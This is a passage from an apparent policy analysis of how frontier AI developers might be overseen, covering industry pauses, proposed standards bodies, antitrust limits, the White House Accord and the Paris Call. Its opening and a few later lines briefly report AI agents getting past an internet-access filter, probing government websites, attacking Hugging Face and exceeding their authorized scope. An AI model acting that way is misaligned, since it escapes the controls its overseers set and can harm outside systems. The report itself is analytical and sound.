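OpenAI went further in September, when it stopped a training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. An agent in that run had got past a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

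These pauses delayed the companies' work, so they count for more than a published promise. They also suggest that the payoffs in the game had changed. After the summer's breaches, another accident could have brought lawsuits, official investigations and lost customers, which may have outweighed a few weeks' lead. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again, and most of the pauses came only after an accident. The written pledges were a poor guide to what the companies did, since Anthropic paused work six months after withdrawing its promise to do so.

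On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the warnings behind it irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg implied that a general slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

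### What the Frontier Model Forum can do

The developers already have an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. It publishes guidance on testing models and writing safety frameworks, and has helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Under an agreement announced in March 2025, members can warn one another about flaws in their safeguards, attempts to attack their models, and worrying new capabilities.

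Such warnings are useful because a method that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's. Members also have a reason to share them, much as chemical companies had a reason to explain how to prevent explosions. But the Forum cannot inspect a member's computers, order it to delay a model or fine it. A developer that left would lose the warnings but keep its customers. The Forum is therefore closer to Responsible Care's meetings than to FINRA, whose members cannot stay in business if they leave.

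### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury's version

Hassabis published a plan for something stronger on 14 July 2026, two weeks after the government lifted its order against Fable 5. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that he had spent months discussing it with the Trump administration, European officials and other developers, and that he called the treatment of Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

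He based the proposal on FINRA. Developers would fund the body and at first give it their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Its staff would test for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. The board would have a majority of independent members, along with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew.

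Amodei had proposed a public authority that could block unsafe models, more like the agency that certifies aircraft. The two men agree that developers need an overseer but disagree about who should hold the power.

Within days, news emerged that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for a government version, an independent body that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, adds that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and that banks worried about cyberattacks would have helped to set the standards. The planners had not settled who would pay, which tests the body would use, or what the SEC would do. The SEC's staff know about accounts and share sales, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was yet a listed company.

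Officials had drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed new regulation, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) is consistent with this, reporting that the order failed to win enough support within the administration.

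### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A working group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met several times since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026), and Altman said the leading developers would have to set up a standards body even without official support. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch one without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By 4 December no established news outlet had reported a launch.

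The plan gives the Authority four main tasks:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spelling out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments
- certifying independent auditors

The third task would address a problem that Wang and colleagues identified, since a vague promise is hard to score and a company can easily claim to have kept it. The fourth could matter more, because the Authority could assign, pay and recheck its members' auditors, as the researchers did in the Gujarat trial. But the audited companies would then fund and perhaps control the body that chose their auditors, whereas the researchers in Gujarat worked with a public regulator.

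The working group had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide that work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. CAISI already tests models, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests.

The list of candidates shows how hard it will be to find independent experts. 李 lists Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, among the candidates for senior posts. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers. Barnes runs METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and might want the Authority to certify it as an auditor. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Both know the subject extremely well but would have to withdraw from some of the decisions where their knowledge was most useful.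 The group had not approached everyone on the list.

The larger gap is enforcement, since nobody has said what the Authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Operating since 2023 | Published in July | Stalled | Planned; no confirmed launch |
| Public supervisor | None | American government | SEC | None planned |
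| Tests before release | Publishes guidance on methods | Up to 30 days; voluntary, later compulsory | Undecided | Would support outside tests; might run its own |
| Strongest sanction | Loss of membership | No release in the United States, once tests are compulsory | Undecided | Undecided |

Expulsion would probably be a weak threat for a body this small. If three members each paid $100 million a year, a critical report that drove one of them out would cost the Authority a third of its budget, and the public might take the departure as a sign that the Authority had failed. FINRA has so many members that losing any one of them would barely affect it. A government could strengthen the Authority by buying only from members in good standing, but that would require the public involvement the three companies had been unable to secure.

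The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a response to Hassabis by three former officials and policy experts, compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid the agencies rating their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that a majority of independent board members may not be enough, because their loyalties and interests can shift. It proposes that funding from outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested", while developers pay for shared testing equipment. This division seems sensible, since a company gains much more by weakening a definition than by choosing the testing equipment.

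They also point to a danger that FINRA has never faced in examining brokerages. A test of a frontier model might produce a national secret, such as a new way to attack a power grid. A body with early access to every leading model would attract foreign spies, so it would need better security than the developers have. Without the government's help, it would also struggle to get staff cleared for the classified information that a serious test of weapons knowledge requires.

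### When competitors agree to slow down

Unlike a government agency, a standards body set up by competitors risks violating antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, including most outright agreements to produce less, and weigh the benefits and harms of others.

A court's treatment of such an agreement would therefore depend largely on its wording. If developers agreed not to release any model that failed a particular test for biological weapons knowledge, a court would probably treat this like other product standards and weigh its effects. If they agreed not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP before 2028, they would be limiting output directly. The second agreement would do more to slow the race, but it would be much harder to defend in court.

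The developers would argue that a slower pace protects the public. An association of engineers made a similar argument in the 1970s to defend its ban on members competing on price, saying that low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It held that companies cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress has already decided in favour of competition. A judge might treat the risk of catastrophe differently, but developers could not rely on that.

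Losing would be expensive because successful claimants recover three times their loss. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on three developers' models, and an agreement to slow down keeps prices 5 per cent higher than they would have been. Customers would lose about $5 billion a year, so damages would be about $15 billion for each year of the agreement, and claimants could collect the whole sum from any one of the three developers.

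Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The summer's pauses should be legally safe on their own, since a company that stops its own training run has not made an agreement with anyone. Amodei's call and Altman's reply are harder to defend. Two executives can lawfully express the same opinion in public, but claimants will say that private meetings about a standards body gave them the chance to turn that opinion into a joint plan.

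Encouragement from the White House would not protect the developers from antitrust liability. In the 1930s, oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that tacit approval by officials gave no immunity. Formal supervision can give immunity. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the exchange's members fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC the power to review them. The stalled Treasury plan might have given developers similar protection if Congress had given the SEC clear authority over AI standards, but a purely private Authority would have no such protection.

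Existing law could partly protect the developers from antitrust suits. The Justice Department can review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue, but its answer does not bind private claimants. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards organizations owe for their standard-setting, but it does not protect the companies that take part, and the organization must have open procedures and a balance of interests. An Authority run by three competitors might not qualify. The Defense Production Act offers a stronger defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement if the government sponsors it and competition officials monitor the meetings. The government used that power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Using it to make companies produce less would be hard to justify, so a real agreement on the pace of development probably needs a new law.

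### Public power in private hands

The Authority is voluntary, so the constitutional limits on handing government power to private groups do not yet apply to it. They would matter in the second stage of Hassabis's plan, when a developer that failed the body's tests could not release its model in America.

The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set working hours for everyone else in the industry. The Court struck this down, partly because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, it accepted a revised coal law under which boards of producers proposed prices and a public commission approved them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it also accepted an arrangement in which a private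 company made the calculations and a federal agency kept the final decision.

A frontier AI body could follow the same pattern by testing models and recommending results for a public agency to confirm or reject. The agency would need staff who understood the tests. Otherwise its approval would be a formality, and a court might recognize it as one. This is another weakness of the Treasury plan, because the SEC would have to build this expertise from almost nothing. CAISI already has the expertise but lacks the legal power to decide.

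Under the Alpine ruling, a private body may have to wait for public review before it closes a business. If a large developer's new model failed a test, the developer could keep selling its old models during a two-month agency review, so a judge might accept a temporary ban on the new one. A start-up with no other product could run out of money in that time. The body might therefore need a faster appeal for small companies, which are the most likely to distrust it.

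### Who would be shut out

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote on 13 September that the leading American companies were forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he disputed who should write the guardrails, not the need for them. AI Central's opinion article *Incumbent Advantage* similarly argues that the developers' campaign for safety rules imposes costs that only established companies can bear. It adds that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the campaign a moat strategy, meaning a way of keeping competitors out.

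If the tests, auditors and safety staff that a standard requires cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A standard might also require a company to watch for misuse and switch off a dangerous model, which developers that publish their weights cannot do for copies already on other people's computers. Such a standard could therefore rule out open release, even if it was not meant to harm those developers.

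Companies have abused standards bodies before. In 1980, manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring feared competition from plastic ones. They recruited new members to pack the annual meeting of the association that wrote the main US electrical code, and the meeting narrowly voted against approving plastic. The Supreme Court later upheld damages against one of the manufacturers in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). The companies had claimed that plastic was a fire hazard, and safety arguments that may be partly true are convenient for excluding rivals.

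Hassabis replies that his rules would apply to every frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. The body would set the qualifying scores and update them regularly. A small company with a less capable model would have nothing to submit, and one that qualified would gain prestige from being tested. His proposed board also includes open-source representatives.

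This answers the complaint about cost fairly well, at least for companies far from the frontier, but it does less to answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. According to 李, the Authority would probably not cover Meta and most open-model developers in its first round, but it could once their models reached the threshold. They would then face standards their competitors had already written. The Authority could meet much of the objection by giving these developers seats from the start and publishing the reasons for each standard. Someone would also have to check whether each requirement reduced a danger or merely described how Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already worked.

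Exempting open models altogether would not be a good answer, because a dangerous model is hardest to recall once its weights are published. Hassabis himself expects dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities to reach open models within 18 months.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had helped to stall the federal body, both signed. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

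Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. CNA reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates.

| Control | What the companies promised | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
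| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Independently assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first control covers training as well as use, so unlike most of the measures in earlier sections, it applies to the internal tests in which the summer's breaches began. Its wording on hacking also appears to be a direct response to those breaches.

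The audit is weaker than it sounds. Like the Illinois audits, it measures each company against its own intentions, and the auditor starts work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could receive favourable reports that mean different things. The companies also don't have to publish the reports.

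AI Central argues that every signatory already had these controls and that the Accord required less than several signatories had publicly demanded that month. The December dates cast some doubt on the first claim, because a company that already had an external auditor would not need a deadline for hiring one. They also provide deadlines, which the Accord lacked, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

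The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which overlaps with the planned Authority's work. Six companies may be more representative than three, and they include Meta, the most prominent absentee from the Authority's working group. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings could also raise antitrust concerns. Under the Socony-Vacuum ruling, the president's signature on the Accord is unlikely to protect the companies if they go beyond safety standards and discuss how fast to release models.

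The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* leaves open whether the steps should "over time" become law. Supporters can see this possibility as the threat that makes self-regulation work. AI Central sees it as the main benefit to the signatories, who would have written the future rules and shown that they complied before anyone else had to. Both readings depend on someone in government being willing to act.

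That decision may become clearer early next year. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, so its report is due about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force with three other officials, including Ferguson, whose agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers and could also bring an antitrust case against them. The report is due a day after the last of the Accord's deadlines, so the Force may know whether the board committees met but will hardly be able to judge how effective they were.

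### The Paris Call

Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, joined a broader pledge on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, developers and researchers. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed the pledge, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the other two commitments were accountability for everyone involved in AI and better sharing of information and early warnings between countries and organizations.

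Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the signatories set no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked enforcement. The declaration contains no penalties, and the Dutch government published it as a diplomatic statement on Government.nl (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

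Cohere signed the Paris commitments alongside two of the companies that Gomez, its chief executive, had accused of forming a cartel. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which both depend on open models, also signed. This supports Gomez's claim that he objected to who wrote the rules, not to having rules. It also suggests that a body that includes governments and smaller developers could attract companies that would not join the Authority. But the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Google is one of the Authority's three planners, so the Paris signatories could not build a common framework for all frontier AI without it.

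## How state capacity, political incentives and firm structure affect the choice

The table puts the first section's five questions to all nine cases, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Case and status | What the overseer sees | What it can stop | Who pays | How fast its rules change | Who can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls: in force | Licence papers and a few sites abroad | Chip exports and large foreign rentals | Taxpayers | Overnight for one company; three years for rented chips | Smugglers; developers in America |
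| American release controls: in force, with voluntary reviews | Models shortly before release | Release, on disputed legal grounds | Taxpayers | Within hours, by order | Developers that decline a review |
| EU and Australia: EU in force, Australia announced | Notices, documents and, in the EU, models on demand | Sales in their own markets | Taxpayers; developers pay for their own tests | Years for a law, months for a code | Companies that stay out of the market |
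| China: registration in force, export licences in draft | Test results before a public launch | Public services; exports, under the draft | Taxpayers and developers | At once, or over years | Developers using models internally |
| Compute permits: proposed | Reported training compute | Training beyond the permits held | Developers, if they buy permits at auction | Whenever officials reset the cap | Developers that train abroad or relabel training as use |
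| Licensed auditors: state laws enacted, federal bill pending | Company records and safeguards | Nothing under the state laws; a model, under the federal bill | Developers | Auditors can change methods at any time | Companies below the size limits; anyone in California |
| Liability and insurance: in force; compulsory catastrophe cover proposed | What the customer shows the insurer | Cover, but not the model | Developers, through premiums | At each renewal | Developers that go without cover |
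| Older industry bodies: in force in other industries | Members' offices and plants | A brokerage, with public review; no reactor or chemical plant | Members | As members agree; FINRA needs public approval | Chemical companies, but hardly any broker or reactor operator |
| Developers' pledges and Standards Authority: pledges in force, body planned | What members disclose | Only what each developer agrees to stop | Developers | At will, including withdrawal | Anyone who does not join |

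Today, only the Chinese government clearly has the means to halt a training run on its own territory. Most other overseers act on chips before a run or on the model after it.

### Four parts of state capacity

Overseeing AI requires expertise, access to information, legal power and speed, and a government can have one without the others. CAISI's staff can test a model but cannot give its developer an order. The Commerce Department could cut off access to Fable 5 in an evening, based on a report by Amazon's researchers and an assessment it has not published. The Chinese government can stop any company but learns little about internal tests from registration. The European Commission has been able to demand documents and source code since August, but in late November it was still asking about incidents from the summer.

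Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that governments lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate developers' models independently. The EU now has the legal authority, but the gap in resources is harder to close. In 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than a major developer spends in a week.

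Regimes need different parts of this capacity. Chip controls require inspectors abroad and legal authority over foreign resellers, but little knowledge of AI, because an inspector can count processors without understanding what they compute. A government that decides whether models can be released needs all four parts, since its officials have to judge an unfamiliar model within weeks and defend the decision in court.

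If developers trade permits for training compute, officials don't have to choose who trains models, but someone still has to verify how much compute developers use, punish cheating and lower the cap as algorithms improve. Compulsory insurance leaves inspection to insurers, but if the government also covers losses larger than insurers can pay, its officials need their own estimate of the risk.

A government needs fewer staff if it licenses auditors to examine developers. Suppose ten developers each need 20 specialists to examine them. A government that does all the work itself employs 200, while one that licenses auditors and repeats one examination in five employs 40. Those 40 must be able to repeat the hardest tests, so a government that cannot recruit them cannot supervise the auditors either. An industry association needs the fewest officials from day to day, but its members must believe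 that the government could take over.

Private bodies can usually revise a test faster than a legislature can, but not fast enough to help during an attack as short as the one in July.

### What voters said in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, a Senate majority of 56 to 44, and 30 governorships. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would harm society more than help it.

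It is less clear how much AI influenced their votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports what seem to be the same answers, 23 per cent "crucial" and 33 per cent "major", but describes them as being about data centres alone. The AP Voter Poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026), found that about a quarter of voters considered AI crucial, while nine in ten called the cost of living a crucial or major factor.

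Data centres and dangerous models are different problems. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, including a ban in Ohio, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). In the article's August survey, 65 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre in their community. When asked why, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. A ban on data centres limits where developers can put chips, but it does not require anyone to test a model. It could also drive training abroad, where American officials would see less of it.

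A Gallup poll from September 2025, reported by Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, is better evidence of support for safety rules. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters did not want one in their area. Legislators from both parties can therefore expect some reward from voters for being strict with the industry, though perhaps more for blocking a data centre than for funding inspectors.

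### Campaign money on both sides

The AI industry funded political groups on both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which favours stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Both figures come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

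According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The win rates can't be used to judge which group spent its money better, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats.

Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost a Democratic primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Other legislators could take his defeat as a warning. But the campaign against him angered OpenAI's employees, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In November, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's, were elected to Congress.

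Political spending probably has the most influence where voters pay the least attention. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Leading the Future put $27.38 million into primaries because it thought spending worked better there. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of general elections.

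The industry's opponents also face a harder task in Congress, because a company that wants no law only has to stop a bill at one step. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must find four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. If everyone voted, that would take 11 more senators and 31 more representatives than they have.

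### Fear of losing to China

*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) says Leading the Future defends AI's growth as critical to countering China. One of the group's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate for promoting American technology investment in the race to beat China, but did not mention AI. Chatham House thinks the US-China rivalry makes enforceable international limits politically untenable for now. Washington does not want to constrain its own industry by treaty, and Beijing cannot accept inspectors who would see confidential weights and training methods.

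Fear of falling behind China has made Congress stricter about chip exports. Congress favours measures that hold back Chinese developers and is less willing to support those that delay American ones. A cap on training compute is therefore much harder to defend in Washington than a duty to report incidents or isolate agents, which would delay developers little. Congress would probably not consider permits unless China had a similar cap.

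### Surviving a change of government

An arrangement that rests on a president's signature can be undone by the next president. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duties and abandoned Biden's chip quotas, and a successor could do the same to the June order and the White House Accord in 2029. Policy can also change under the same president, as Trump's policy on chip sales to China did within a year.

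Oversight lasts longer when it rests on a statute. FINRA still depends on a law from 1938, and the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 without removing the duties on frontier developers. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes an American law hard to pass, but it would also protect that law from repeal. A hostile government can still cut an agency's budget without repealing the law behind it. A levy on developers would provide steadier funding, as long as the developers could not set its size.

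Private arrangements don't have to survive elections, but competition can still undo them. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause a year into a president's term, without a change of government. Permits might be surprisingly durable, because companies that own them would lose an asset if a new government abolished the system. Those companies would also fight any reduction of the cap that took permits away from them.

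### Few developers, fewer owners of chips

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of frontier developers in the United States in 2025 at five to ten, and CNAS has counted at least seven strong ones in China. The research organization Epoch AI identifies OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI divisions of Google and Meta as the five with the most computing power.

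Ownership of chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most, thanks to chips it designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, so an overseer could reach them through their suppliers. This would work less well for Google and Meta, which mostly use their own chips. A supplier is also a doubtful overseer of a customer it competes with, as Google does with Anthropic.

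The five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the total. The remaining half could support at least three more companies of OpenAI's size if its current users gave it up, so an overseer cannot assume that the list of frontier developers will stay the same.

Companies can agree more easily when there are few of them. Five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while the 160 members of Responsible Care formed 12,720. But a permit market works poorly with only five companies, because a seller would often be supplying its closest competitor. Each auditor would also have very few possible clients.

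One large company that stays outside an industry agreement can undo it. Suppose that five developers each earn 20. Four agree to delay their next models for more tests, and each loses a quarter of its business to the fifth. The members now earn 15 each and the outsider earns 40. If one member leaves, the remaining three still lose 5 each, and the two outsiders split that business equally. The company that left now earns 27.5 instead of 15, so the other members have good reason to leave too.

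The outsider's size matters because it needs chips to serve new customers. If it could take on only 2 more units of business, each of the four members would lose just 0.5 and might stay. Meta, which is absent from the Standards Authority's working group, is much too large to ignore. The three planners cannot bind it, so that would require a law.

### How long a restriction lasts

A developer outside the oversight regime that publishes its model's weights does not need many chips to serve users, because they run the model on their own. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore limits how long any regime can keep a capability from spreading.

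How far Chinese models lag depends on the measure. The largest released ones used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by ChinaTalk's account, roughly what GPT-4 used, which puts them more than three years behind in training compute. The gap in capabilities is much smaller because algorithms improved threefold a year, so the same compute could do 27 times as much after three years. Hassabis's forecast of 18 months for dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities is a guess, but it gives an idea of the time available.

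Eighteen months could be enough to repair vulnerable software or improve the screening of DNA orders. A regime that only delays releases achieves little if nobody uses the time for this work.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Because so few companies develop frontier AI, a law could cover a type of company without first defining a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI.

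Legislators may not be able to define training compute well enough to base a law on it. Officials would have to decide whether to count the operations used to generate artificial training data, and whether to count a failed run twice after a restart. Small models can also outperform larger ones. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, although its training compute was almost certainly below 10^26 FLOP. A law that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

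Spending is easier to check in a company's accounts, and the list of big spenders changes more slowly than the list of powerful models. A law aimed at companies can also cover dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as an employee who sabotages security systems or a thief who steals a training method. In OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agents ran on two models, and the failure lay in how the company isolated them.

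But a company spending $50 million could copy much of a leading model's ability through distillation and stay far below the spending limit. The limit also wouldn't cover people who modify published weights at home. A regulator would need the power to add smaller companies, much as the European Commission can designate smaller models. The FRONTIER Act has spending tests too, but they apply only above its compute threshold, so they wouldn't cover a company that spends billions on several models below that threshold.

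Company-level regulation suits auditors, insurers and public inspectors, who already examine whole organizations. It helps little with permits, which still require someone to count the compute used in each training run.

### Rating the ways to check models in use

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the sequel to the hardware study discussed earlier, compares 20 ways of overseeing models while customers use them, such as recording each customer's use, filtering answers and switching off a running model. Fifteen rely on technology that commercial providers already use, mostly for billing and preventing abuse.

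Ansari then rates every method under each of four arrangements. A method is a "lever" if it is a central tool for whoever is in charge, "supporting" if it helps without being central, "irrelevant" if it is not useful, and "blocked" if it cannot operate.

| Who is in charge | Lever | Supporting | Irrelevant | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country's regulator | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Several countries by agreement | 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
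| Cloud platforms and model marketplaces | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Developers regulating themselves | 1 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Self-regulation is the weakest option. The only method it can use is showing a model's written reasoning to inspectors, which developers can agree on more easily than a law can prescribe. It can't use the other three methods because they produce technical proof of what ran on a machine, which is of little use unless somebody independent checks it.

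The result depends heavily on how self-regulation is defined. Ansari defines it as developers acting "without an independent certification institution" and without legal power to compel anyone. FINRA would not count as self-regulation under this definition, and the Standards Authority might not either if it certified independent auditors. Adding a certifier would not by itself change the ranking, because even if all three blocked methods became levers, self-regulation would have four, still fewer than any other arrangement. To get more, the developers would need some power over companies that refuse.

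The totals are one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the methods were for use, but nobody repeated the 80 ratings behind the table. Adding up the ratings also gives a usage record the same weight as an off switch. The high score for marketplaces does not support permits or insurance, because Ansari uses "marketplaces" to mean cloud companies that set conditions for the models they host. Those companies lose control of a model once people can run it on their own computers.

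### The United States now

The federal government has most of the capacity it needs to oversee frontier AI, but that capacity is spread across different offices. A statute could connect them by giving CAISI a right of access and letting the Commerce Department impose short-term restrictions that a court can review. The statute would have the best chance of passing if it required incident reports and secure testing, which barely delay American developers.

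The FRONTIER Act is the nearest candidate for a federal law, but its Republican co-author had not accepted the Democrats' changes by 1 December. If Congress passes nothing, much of the new law will probably come from the states, where Democrats took full control of six more governments in November. States can require audits and fine companies, but they have no equivalent of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Congress may still override their laws.

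An industry association would be useful for sharing warnings and developing tests, but it cannot yet do more because Meta is not a member and members face no penalties. Tradable permits suit America least, because the market would have only about five buyers, no independent measurement, and a cap that applied to American firms but not to their Chinese competitors.

### A capable state with few developers

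France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, but one or two companies are too few to form a national association or permit market. Licensed auditors would not help much either. If officials rechecked one annual audit in five, with two developers they would repeat an examination only once every two and a half years, too rarely to stay in practice. Examining both companies directly would be simpler. At 20 specialists per company, this would take 40 people, the same number that supervised the auditors of ten developers in the earlier example.

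The harder problem is political, because a government with only one developer wants it to succeed. According to Chatham House, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. An overseer that answers to someone other than the national government helps. The European Commission supervises Mistral, so the French government cannot excuse the company on its own. Canada has no such authority above it, but it could invite foreign testers and publish their findings.

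### A state with no developers

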